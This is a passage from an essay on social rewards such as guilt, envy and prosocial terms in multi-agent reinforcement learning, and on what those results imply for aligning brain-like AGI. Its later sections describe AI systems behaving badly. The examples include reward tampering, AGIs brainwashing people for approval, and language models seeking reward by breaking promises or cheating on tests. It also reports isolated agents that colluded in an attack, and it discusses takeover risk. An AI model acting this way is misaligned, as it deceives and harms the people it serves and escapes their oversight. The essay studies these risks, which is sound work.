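Most of the social rewards described so far take the other agents' rewards as an input. In a group of five, for instance, an inequity-averse agent needs the other four agents' rewards at every step, and it has to get them from the simulator because it can't observe them in the orchard. Outside a simulation, those numbers seldom exist. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. People can see someone eat an apple but not how much that person enjoys it. The success of these rewards in simulation is therefore little evidence that agents could learn to cooperate without such information.

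### How innate reactions could find their targets

Brains face a harder version of this problem. In Steven Byrnes's account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem issue rewards, while the cortex learns a model of the world from scratch by finding unlabeled patterns in what a person senses. If an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies the listener is stupid, some pattern of neurons represents this. But that pattern formed during the listener's lifetime, so the genome cannot specify a connection from it to an innate reaction. Learning the connection would require a signal that indicates when the reaction is appropriate, and the source of that signal would also need explaining. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

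For some instincts, a crude innate detector could supply the signal. Byrnes suggests that a gosling's brainstem detects roughly mother-like objects and, between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, uses those detections to train a predictor that takes what the gosling sees as input. The predictor then stops changing, and the gosling follows whatever activates it, even a boot. A similar detector for another person's success or disappointment is hard to imagine, because these can look like almost anything.

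Byrnes proposes that most social instincts work by reusing the brain's predictions about itself. Suppose part of a person's brain has learned to predict a cringe when someone punches them in the stomach. The idea of another person being punched in the stomach overlaps with the idea of being punched there oneself, so it should activate the same predictor, but more weakly. Byrnes calls this brief activation a "transient empathetic simulation". The predictor's output reaches the innate circuits by a fixed route, so they can react to it without interpreting the rest of the model.

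This sketch of a mechanism has gaps. The innate circuits need a way to tell the echo apart from the person's own feelings. Ordinary error correction would also teach the predictor to ignore punches that land on other people, since these never hurt the observer. Byrnes thinks the circuits could withhold the correction if they detected that the signal was an echo.

Someone who read another person's feelings perfectly could still respond with either sympathy or schadenfreude. Byrnes once used envy as the main example but now doubts that it is a social instinct. A child who sees another child with a juice box may just be frustrated about not having juice, and might feel the same in front of an empty shelf. If so, Fehr and Schmidt's envy weight may describe how people behave without reflecting any innate comparison of rewards.

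### Comparison in the brain's reward system

Brain scans show that people's reward signals respond to what others receive. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), pairs of people lay in adjacent scanners and earned money for correct answers in an estimation task. The other person's pay affected activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards such as food and money.

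*Neural responses to advantageous and disadvantageous inequity* (Fliessbach, Phillipps and colleagues, 2012) used the same procedure with 64 people to separate the effect of being paid less than another person from that of being paid more. Pairs of participants judged how many dots had appeared on a screen, and when both were right, a computer chose their payments at random. Several months later, the participants rated how pleasant each outcome was, from −5 to 5. The table compares cases in which a participant received about €60.

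| Other person's pay | Average rating | Striatum response compared with equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | 1.3 | weaker |
| €60 | 4.0 | (baseline) |
| €30 | 3.5 | no significant difference |

Each euro of difference lowered the rating almost three times as much when the participant was behind as when they were ahead. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. The striatum's response, however, showed no sign of guilt and was slightly stronger when the participant was ahead. Sixteen participants preferred equal pay to being ahead, nine preferred being ahead, and the rest were indifferent.

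A 2010 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seems to have found the opposite. According to Caltech, where most of the team worked, the researchers put 40 volunteers in pairs, gave one member of each pair $50 and the other nothing, and then scanned their brains while presenting possible further payments to both. In those who started with nothing, reward regions responded strongly to their own payments and hardly at all to the other person's. In those who started with $50, the same regions responded more to the other person's payments than to their own.

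Fliessbach and colleagues think the difference comes from the participants' starting positions. Their participants began as equals, whereas Tricomi's richer participants had a lead that the later payments did not threaten, so they may have focused more on fairness. If so, the brain's equivalent of a guilt weight varies with the situation, whereas designers usually fix that weight before training.

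Activity in a reward region is also weak evidence about what someone wants. A critic writing in Discover was not fully convinced by the Tricomi study because the brain activity it used as evidence of a mental state could have other causes. By the same reasoning, we could conclude that people find lions attractive because their pupils dilate when they see one, although fear also dilates pupils. In the two scanning studies, participants' ratings of being ahead did not match their striatal responses to it. Fliessbach's participants rated being ahead below equality, although their striatum did not respond less to it. Tricomi's richer participants showed the reverse pattern.

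Recordings from single neurons in monkeys are more precise. In *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum*, Báez-Mendoza, van Coeverden and Schultz (2015) had two monkeys take turns at a touchscreen task that earned juice for one, both or neither. Of 152 neurons in the striatum, 31 at some point tracked whether the monkey was behind or ahead without also tracking its own reward, and 34 tracked both together. Only one monkey changed its behaviour in response to inequity. It reacted faster when behind and slower when ahead, and both effects disappeared when the other animal's juice went into a bucket instead.

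None of these experiments shows how a brain estimates another individual's reward, because the participants saw that reward on a screen. People saw sums of money, and monkeys saw circles or bars whose meaning they had learned. *Mine or ours?* studies a more natural comparison in a game about a shared resource. It proposes that people learn from the difference between their own outcome and how much they see others harvest.

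### Applying one's own reward model to others

Mohamed and colleagues built agents that have to make this kind of estimate. During training, each agent receives a record of what every other agent observed and did, but not what reward it got. The agent then works as follows:

1. It trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this model to another agent's record, to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place.
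3. It adds up these estimates in a fading trace, like the traces of true rewards that Hughes and colleagues used.
4. It uses the traces in an ordinary social reward, such as a prosocial or inequity-averse one.

The agent stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them. Otherwise, an agent that had switched to cleaning full-time would soon forget what eating an apple looks like and could no longer recognise it in others.

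The method resembles Byrnes's proposal in that a predictor trained on the agent's own experience also responds to someone else's experience. Unlike a brain, however, each agent receives the other's observations from the other's point of view, and every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to. An apple eaten by another agent therefore looks the same as one the agent eats itself, which avoids most of the symbol grounding problem.

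A trace makes an agent that has been cleaning look poor even if it is about to eat, so Mohamed and colleagues also tested a look-ahead. The agent uses its critic, the network that estimates how much reward to expect, to estimate the value of being in the other agent's position, and adds this value to the trace.

### Two places to use the estimate

An agent can learn from the estimate in two ways. The first is to add the social term to the agent's reward, as most earlier studies did with true rewards. Both the policy and the critic then learn from the combined reward.

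The second leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes only the policy update. An actor-critic agent normally reinforces an action according to its score, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Here the agent also calculates a score for each of the other agents, using its own reward model and critic. For a prosocial agent, the strength of reinforcement is then

own score + α × (average score of the others)

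so an action gains credit when things go unexpectedly well for others at the same time.

Inequity aversion worked well only when the estimate of how others were doing was used in the reward. An agent that is ahead then loses reward and can learn to avoid being ahead. When the estimate is used in the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the scores of others, without penalising the lead itself. Prosocial agents generally did better with the estimate in the policy update. However, this method averages over all the other agents, so the effect of any single action shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, the lever-and-door game, these agents did well with up to ten players but earned nothing with twelve.

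### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each type of agent using three training runs with different random seeds, then trained new agents on eight other seeds.

In Escape Room with five players, self-interested agents never learned to pull the lever. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17 points, whether they used true rewards or estimates with the look-ahead. The agents using estimates had learned from their own exits that the open door is worth 10 points, so they could recognise its value to others. But the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode.

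Adding a longer memory of who had been ahead in past episodes made the agents share this role, but their total fell to about 13 because they coordinated poorly. Each agent independently pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three of them pulled it only 18% of the time.

In Clean Up, also with five agents, the self-interested group collected 248 apples. The table compares four groups with social rewards:

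| Social reward | Source of others' rewards | Apples | Poorest agent's apples | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Prosocial, in the policy update | estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse | true rewards | 964 | 96 | at least 71% |
| Inequity-averse, with look-ahead | estimates | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

The last group produced about 12% less than the most productive one but divided the apples almost equally. It divided the cleaning less evenly. An equal split would have given the two poorest agents 40% of the cleaning.

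The look-ahead may explain most of the difference between the agents with estimates and the inequity-averse agents with true rewards. The agents with true rewards did not have it, and adding it to the agents with estimates doubled their harvest. The comparison therefore does not show that estimates are better than true rewards. Estimates also do not guarantee fairness. When prosocial agents used them in the reward instead of the policy update, the group collected 1,512 apples, but the poorest agent again got none.

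The small loss of production also applies only to groups of five. With seven agents, the inequity-averse group with estimates and the look-ahead collected about 1,000 apples, while prosocial agents with true rewards collected 2,609. With three agents, inequity-averse agents collected 820 apples with true rewards and 664 with estimates.

In Commons Harvest, with seven agents, prosocial agents had a collective return of 657 when they used true rewards and 416 when they used estimates in the policy update. Self-interested agents had a collective return of 211. However, one agent received about 560 of the 657 points. Estimates were least reliable in this game, partly because the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned.

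Inequity-averse agents with true rewards had an average collective return of −1,935. Each hit lowers the collective return by 51 points, so this equals about 38 hits per episode, before counting any apples. The average is very imprecise (95% confidence interval ±4,576) because the runs differed enormously. Inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards earned 271, but they also had a weaker envy penalty and so less reason to fire. In groups of nine, their return also collapsed, to −5,735, so hiding the true rewards does not reliably prevent fights.

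### When agents see less or want different things

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Each of these agents received the others' windows as its record of what they had observed.

Prosocial agents that used estimates of others' rewards in the policy update continued to cooperate. They collected about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, and 1,725 with a memory of past observations. The inequity-averse agents that had shared very evenly when they had a full view collected no apples without memory and about 400 with it.

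The problem was the look-ahead, since the estimated rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true ones. An agent now had to judge another's prospects from a part of the map where it might never have been, and it reacted to gaps that did not exist. Agents with estimated rewards collected no apples with the look-ahead and 111 without it. Agents with true rewards also collected none when the look-ahead was added, while similar agents without it collected 573.

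Each agent's reward model valued apples for the other agents at what they were worth to the agent itself. Its estimates were therefore wrong for some of the others when two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples at 2 points each. Agents using these estimates still divided the returns more evenly than agents using the true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent got 224 points with estimates and 117 with true rewards.

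This test could not show whether such mistakes do harm, because agents that knew the true values did not act on them either. The difference in rewards was also mild, at two points for an apple instead of one. If one agent earned reward from apples and another from something the first had never found rewarding, the first agent's model would not show how well the second was doing.

### Setting the strength of guilt from human data

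Designers also have to choose how strong a social reward should be, usually by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to base the strength of guilt on human data instead. They used data from 40 participants in a gambling experiment described in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. On each trial, the participant chose for both players, the partner chose for both, or the participant played alone. The choice was always between a safe payment and a lottery. When either player chose the lottery for both, each had a separate 50% chance of the higher payment. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

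A participant's happiness fell more after a partner's bad result if the participant had made the choice, and this effect was associated with activity in the left anterior insula, a region of the cortex. This kind of guilt depends on being responsible for a bad outcome, whereas an inequity-averse agent's guilt depends only on having more reward than others.

Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of result changed people's happiness. They then subtracted the effect of a partner's bad result when the participant was responsible from its effect when the partner was. This gave a weight, w, of 1.118. They used it to train two agents that took turns choosing for both in a similar game. After choosing the lottery, the agent responsible received

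own payment − w × (how far the partner's payment fell below the lottery's average)

with the result divided by 30 to keep the numbers small. The agent knew its partner's payment exactly, so it did not have to estimate how the partner was doing.

Suppose the lottery pays either 15 points more or 15 points less than its average. The partner then falls 15 points short half the time, so the average penalty is 7.5w. An agent should gamble only if the lottery's average exceeds the safe payment by more than this. The table gives that margin for the four weights that Mehta and Shah tested, along with how often their trained agents chose the safe payment:

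| Weight w | Margin needed to gamble | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 15% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 46% |

People choosing for themselves and a partner took the safe payment 48% of the time, so the calibrated agents came closest to human behavior. The penalty clearly made agents more cautious on a partner's behalf, but the evidence for this weight is weak. Its standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah trained each type of agent on only one random seed, which makes the difference between 40% and 46% hard to interpret. Although they call the weight neurally calibrated, they calculated it from the happiness ratings alone, without the brain scans.

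The units do not match either. The weight is in points of happiness per bad result, but the agents' reward multiplies it by a shortfall in payment. If participants had rated the same feelings from 0 to 10, the weight would have been about 0.11, and the agents would probably have gambled almost as often as agents with no guilt.

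## What the results do and do not show about brain-like AGI

Mehta and Shah used people's happiness ratings to set the strength of a single social term. Steven Byrnes wants to borrow much more from people, by working out which innate drives make them kind and building modified versions of those drives into a brain-like AGI. The experiments in Pong, Cleanup and the other games are relevant to this plan because they also changed agents' behaviour by changing their rewards. But most of the agents were small networks that faced similar agents, and no human's welfare depended on what they learned.

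### Innate drives as a starting point

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes assumes that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is an actor-critic learner, like the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, but it also learns a model of the world. Its reward function serves the role of innate drives in people. The machine starts out as a "ruthless sociopath AI", which lies and cheats when that serves its ends, and its programmers want to know what reward function to write instead. Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction and offers his ideas as a starting point.

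Sympathy Reward, which is positive when a friend feels pleasure, would be dangerous on its own in a very capable machine. An AGI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes therefore adds a second drive, Approval Reward, which is positive when a friend or idol has good feelings about the agent and negative when they have bad ones. Byrnes argues that in people this drive leads to pride in being honest and helpful and to respect for what others want, and that these restrain Sympathy Reward.

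Both drives change sign when the other person is an enemy. Sympathy turns into schadenfreude, and approval turns into "Provocation Reward", which makes people want to pick fights. Byrnes suggests fixing the setting so that the AGI never regards anyone as an enemy. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. However, the AGI may need to have an emotion itself to recognise it in others, so Byrnes allows that spite might have to stay in at a very low level, or for part of training.

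### Status as a by-product of approval

The plan omits any drive for status, although many people believe humans have one. In a 2026 discussion of the proposal, Byrnes argued that status itself is too abstract to be an innate goal. The genome would have to pick out the idea of high standing from everything a person learns, which runs into the symbol grounding problem. A reaction to someone feeling good while paying attention to you is a simpler target, and Byrnes thinks status-seeking, credit-seeking and norm-following all come from it.

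According to the status theory, people bring a friend good news so that the friend will think more highly of them afterwards, whereas on Byrnes's theory the friend's pleasure is rewarding at that moment and the higher opinion is a side effect. Byrnes concedes that the two theories mostly predict the same behaviour. They differ when someone stands up for a principle that everyone around them scorns. Byrnes explains such cases by adding that people get a weaker form of the same reward from imagining how they would look to someone they admire, even a fictional character.

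Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain this way. Punishment earns approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes's answer is that people first become angry with those who get in their way and treat them as enemies. Others then learn to infer from someone's anger what that person values. If this is right, an AGI that never regards anyone as an enemy may also be little inclined to enforce norms. Wei and colleagues' agents had a similar limitation, since their reward gave them no intrinsic motive to punish free-riders.

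Other researchers think norms have their own psychological machinery. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a norm system that learns a community's rules, keeps a person's behaviour in line with them and motivates the person to punish violations. Byrnes also still lists the innate "drive to feel feared", proposed in the earlier post *Social status part 2/2*, as separate from the approval drive, so approval would explain prestige but not dominance through fear.

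The experiments cannot settle this dispute, because no agent had to learn what status was. The simulator tracked every agent's points, and the researchers subtracted one agent's from another's. Programmers could do the same in a brain-like AGI wherever there is a score to compare, so they could make status an innate goal even if evolution could not.

### Why the experiments are relevant

The best evidence that these results are relevant to brain-like AGI comes from studies that changed only the reward. Tampuu and colleagues kept the game, networks and learning algorithm the same, and their Pong players went from trying to win every point to keeping the ball in play. Hughes and colleagues gave the same kind of learner a penalty either for earning more than others (guilt) or for earning less (envy). Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup and envy mainly in Harvest, so the form of a social reward term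 matters as well as its sign.

The payoff tables are even more general because they do not depend on the learning algorithm. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a competitive weight above 0.25 makes it better to defect against a cooperator. This applies to any agent that maximises this reward, whether it is a network with 32 units per layer or a brain-like AGI.

The failures in these experiments probably carry over to brain-like AGI better than the successes. A more capable agent should be better at finding ways to harm others if it gets reward for harming them. But if it gets reward for helping, it might discover a way to get that reward without helping, which the small agents could not find.

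### When one side cannot retaliate

Many of the successes depended on agents that could hurt each other or needed each other's help. The envious agents in Harvest protected the orchard by fining those that ate too fast. Conditional cooperators make cheating unprofitable because they stop cooperating with cheats. A superhuman AGI might have nothing to fear from humans and, eventually, no use for their help.

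Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose that the human has no means of retaliating and always cooperates. By defecting, the AGI gains 1 point in every round and, unlike against tit-for-tat, never loses any. The table shows the AGI's reward for each choice:

| AGI's reward | If it cooperates | If it defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 3 | 4 | defect |
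| Competitive, k = 1 | 0 | 4 | defect |
| Envy without guilt | 3 | 4 | defect |
| Prosocial | 3 | 4 − 4a | cooperate if a is above 0.25 |
| Guilt without envy | 3 | 4 − 4β | cooperate if β is above 0.25 |

Only the prosocial reward and guilt can still make the AGI cooperate. The prosocial agent was easy to exploit because it kept cooperating whatever its partner did, but that behavior protects a weaker partner when the prosocial agent is the stronger one.

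These thresholds do not change if the AGI also stops needing the human. Suppose it has 10 points, the human has 1, and it can give up 1 point so that the human gains 3. A prosocial AGI still helps if a is above 0.25. A guilty AGI compares 9 − 5β with 10 − 9β, so it helps if β is above 0.25. However, a powerful agent may have more to gain by not helping. If leaving the human 3 points meant giving up 30 of its own, both thresholds would rise to 0.91, and an AGI that weighed the human's points equally with its own would take everything.

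In Perolat and colleagues' simulated orchard, the only armed agent kept the others out of its territory. It had no social reward, so its behaviour shows how power affects a self-interested learner but not how it would affect a prosocial one.

Byrnes was long undecided about whether human kindness depends on a balance of power. The pessimistic argument is that people are honest partly because they can imagine being caught, whereas a superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible. People with unchecked power do often behave badly. The optimistic argument is that many people also take pride in honesty for its own sake. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only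 if the designer sets them up in the right way, since an AGI that merely feared being caught would wait until it had a very good plan for getting away with it.

### Agents that plan

Leibo and colleagues present their agents as a model of habit. A planner could also consider actions it has never tried, including ones that change what it observes about others.

Suppose an AGI with a guilt weight of 0.6 has 10 apples and a human has 2. The gap of 8 reduces the AGI's reward to 5.2. If it gives the human 4 apples, they have 6 each and its reward rises to 6. But if it can tamper with its own measurements so that the human appears to have 10, it keeps all its apples and its reward rises to 10. An envious agent with less than the human could also close the gap by making the human poorer. This does not require planning, since Hughes and colleagues' envious agents in Harvest learned by trial and error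 to fine agents that were ahead.

Guilt at least limits what the AGI can gain from tampering, because the penalty disappears once the gap appears to be zero. A prosocial reward has no such limit. An AGI that gives equal weight to its own apples and the human's has a reward of 6 in the same situation, but it can raise that to 505 by making the human appear to have 1,000 apples. The heroin drip is a version of this problem, since it raises the pleasure that Sympathy Reward responds to without giving people the lives they want. Approval has a similar problem, and Byrnes warns that an AGI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

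Language models already learn such shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, one of which involved tampering with the reward. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody told them to.

Simple learners can do more than follow habits, though. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that foraging agents without a built-in planner developed implicit planning and a memory for patches of food. Thinking ahead can either help or hurt cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) argues that caring about the future promotes cooperation. Patience does help against tit-for-tat, but only because tit-for-tat retaliates, and in Gathering more patient agents attacked more.

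Byrnes's main reply is that some motives don't aim at a future result. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon character's standards gains nothing by brainwashing the character, because it doesn't exist. This kind of pride is about the action itself. An AGI might need such motives alongside its concern for outcomes, and the two could conflict. For example, an AGI that wanted to maximise pleasure but also to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes thinks an AGI with enough foresight could notice this and object to it. Some strength of Sympathy Reward should also matter without overriding everything else, but nobody knows what that strength is. None of the game-playing agents had a reward designed to produce pride, so the experiments don't help find that strength.

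### Whether humans would count

The experimenters specified which agents each social reward applied to. For example, the sums in Hughes and colleagues' formula run over all the other players. A brain-like AGI would have to learn whom to include, and Byrnes describes two ways this could go wrong. It might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that humans need.

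Byrnes thinks that people start with innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people vary widely on cases in between, such as flies. People may also start to care about bees because their friends do, or learn not to sympathise with someone because it is painful. An AGI's moral circle could shift for similar reasons.

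It is unclear how an AGI trained mostly among other AIs would regard humans. A competitive reward might teach it to treat as a rival anyone who wants the same resources. The AGI might also ignore humans altogether. In El and Zou's experiments, the models learned to win over an audience whose welfare was not part of their reward, and often became more deceptive.

Even an AGI that regarded humans as peers might give them very little weight. Suppose half of its reward depends on its own points and half on the average points of 1,000 others, 999 AIs and one human. The human's points then have a weight of 0.0005. The AGI would give up 1 point for the human's sake only if the human gained more than 1,000.

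A designer could avoid this dilution by giving humans a fixed share of the social term, however many AIs there are. Byrnes also points out that ordinary machine learning can do much of what the innate detectors do, such as recognising human speech. Designers could use it to direct the AGI's sympathy towards people and to choose whose approval it seeks. But recognising a human is easier than knowing how that human is doing. Mohamed and colleagues' agents judged how others were doing by what the agents themselves found rewarding. An AGI that did the same, and had never needed sleep or company, could badly misjudge someone who lacks both.

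### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents may cooperate with each other at someone else's expense, as the teammates in hide-and-seek and the allies in Baker's survival game did. Real systems can also do this. In an August 2026 investigation, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and joined in an attack on another company.

Whether a shared reward encourages AIs to gain at humans' expense depends on who shares it. Suppose two AIs can each gain 1 point by taking 5 points from a human. If only the AIs share a reward, their average rises by 1 and they take the points. If the human's points count equally in the average, it falls by 1 and they do not. So the danger comes more from leaving humans out of the group than from cooperation itself. Rivalry between the AIs would be an unreliable safeguard, because rivals can still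 form alliances, as they did in Gifting.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the incident with the OpenAI agents unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. He still considers the risk of a real takeover exceptionally high.

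### The reward and the learned goal

An AGI may not pursue what its reward function measures, although the argument so far has assumed that it would. Training reinforces behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one well-known example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An agent with a guilt penalty might likewise learn to help others, to avoid situations in which it gets ahead, or to do whatever it expects the reward process to favour.

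That last possibility is called reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader, the process that scores its output, behaves just like one that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two in language models:

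1. They wrote two sets of false documents. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.
2. They trained a copy of the same model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to break an explicit promise to finish the work.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

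The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At a late stage, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more in some tests than in others. Responses to disagreements between other parties changed much less.

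In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Training that rewards cheating may therefore make a model attend more to its grader in general.

The variety of training may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model rarely thinks about reward at the start. Trying to work out what earns reward can help in every game, while a rule such as "run to the right" works in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also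 predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A brain-like AGI would learn from a far wider range of situations than an agent in Cleanup, so a social reward that produced helpful habits in that one game might produce a reward-seeker in the AGI.

There is also evidence that reward-seeking can be confined to particular situations. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests elsewhere. Its refusals broke down when the researchers told it that a grader would score its response and made the grader visible. This is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' view that the tendency to seek reward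 depends on the situation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Good traits can also generalise beyond the situations used in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being in a small share of a model's training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in areas that the training had not covered. A reward-seeker might also do well on such benchmarks by trying to please the graders. However, the traits held up better when users tried to manipulate the model or when further training pushed it towards harmful behaviour, which suggests that it had learned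 more than how to pass a test.

The multi-agent experiments rarely tested what the agents had learned to want. Baker came closest to testing this. The agents kept cooperating without their social reward, so their behaviour did not simply follow the current reward. But they had learned to reciprocate, which does not show that they cared about each other's welfare.

All these language models learned from human writing before their reinforcement learning began, so they already had a concept of honesty and some idea of what a grader might want. A brain-like AGI would form its concepts as it learned, and its motives might develop differently. Byrnes sees a dilemma in how long reward should keep shaping those motives. If it continues to shape them, the AGI may eventually find situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the reward no longer matches what its designers intended. If it stops,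 what the AGI has learned to value may lose its original meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes leans towards continuing, mainly because that is what happens in people.

### Comparing the design options

This table shows how the reward would respond directly to a change in a human's welfare, if the AGI measured it correctly:

| Social term | Human becomes better off | Human becomes worse off |
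|---|---|---|
| None | no change | no change |
| Competitive | falls | rises |
| Prosocial | rises | falls |
| Guilt without envy | rises while the AGI is ahead | falls while the AGI is ahead |
| Approval | depends on what the human thinks of the AGI | depends on what the human thinks of the AGI |

An AGI with no social term in its reward would gain nothing from harming people as an end in itself. Self-interested agents were fairly peaceful in Gathering when apples were plentiful, and wolves hunted together when the rules made it worthwhile. But designers would have to rely on such conditions holding for an agent that might be able to change them. Self-interested learners also ruined the shared resources in Cleanup and Harvest, and in Byrnes's scenario an AGI without social drives is the ruthless one the programmers are trying to replace.

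The evidence is strongest against competitive reward. Even a modest weight on it can eliminate cooperation in a Stag Hunt, and it gives an AGI a reason to harm people even when the AGI has everything it needs. Competition does train skills very effectively, as the agents in Pong and hide-and-seek showed. A designer could try to train those skills in games in which no human has a stake, but the experiments did not test whether agents trained in such games would be competitive outside them.

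The case for prosocial reward is better. In a Stag Hunt, prosocial agents could be less confident that others would cooperate and still cooperate themselves, and the effect of prosocial reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not depend on retaliation. OpenAI's results also give some reason to hope that concern for human well-being can generalise, although the training rewarded traits in conversation and did not measure anyone's welfare. The main weakness is that an AGI could always get more reward by raising its estimate of human welfare, whether or not people wanted what it did to them. A prosocial reward also ignores how welfare is distributed. In Cleanup, agents that shared a reward often let some members do all the work, and an AGI might similarly favour whichever people were easiest to please.

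Guilt without envy looks better for a powerful AGI than it did for the agents in Cleanup. Those agents stopped feeling guilt whenever they fell behind, but a superhuman AGI would nearly always be ahead. It would also have no reason to make people worse off for the sake of equality. It might still waste its own resources to close the gap, and it would have no social reason to help people who had caught up. A more basic difficulty is deciding when an AGI is ahead. The agents' rewards could all be counted in apples, but an AGI might want computing power and a human might want friends. Demir and colleagues' rescaling would measure how well each is doing relative to its own range of outcomes, but someone would have to choose that range for the AGI.

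Approval is the hardest option to judge because none of the games included it. The nearest evidence comes from graders, which express a kind of approval, and the late version of o3 was honest mainly when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Approval is useful to a designer largely as a sign that the AGI has helped, so an AGI that treats approval as the goal has a reason to get it without helping. Byrnes expects that an AGI would flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval and brainwash them if it wanted their eventual approval.

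Byrnes hopes to avoid this by giving the AGI something else to be proud of. People can become proud of a trait because those they admire value it, or because it grows out of something they already enjoy. Someone might take pride in knowing about wine because their friends do, or because they love drinking it. The first source of pride is risky for honesty, since an AGI would probably learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. Byrnes prefers the second, in which the AGI would find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and Approval Reward would turn this into pride in finding and sharing the truth. It would then study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options to people, even when they did not like the answer. Byrnes expects this plan to fail too, but considers the alternatives worse.
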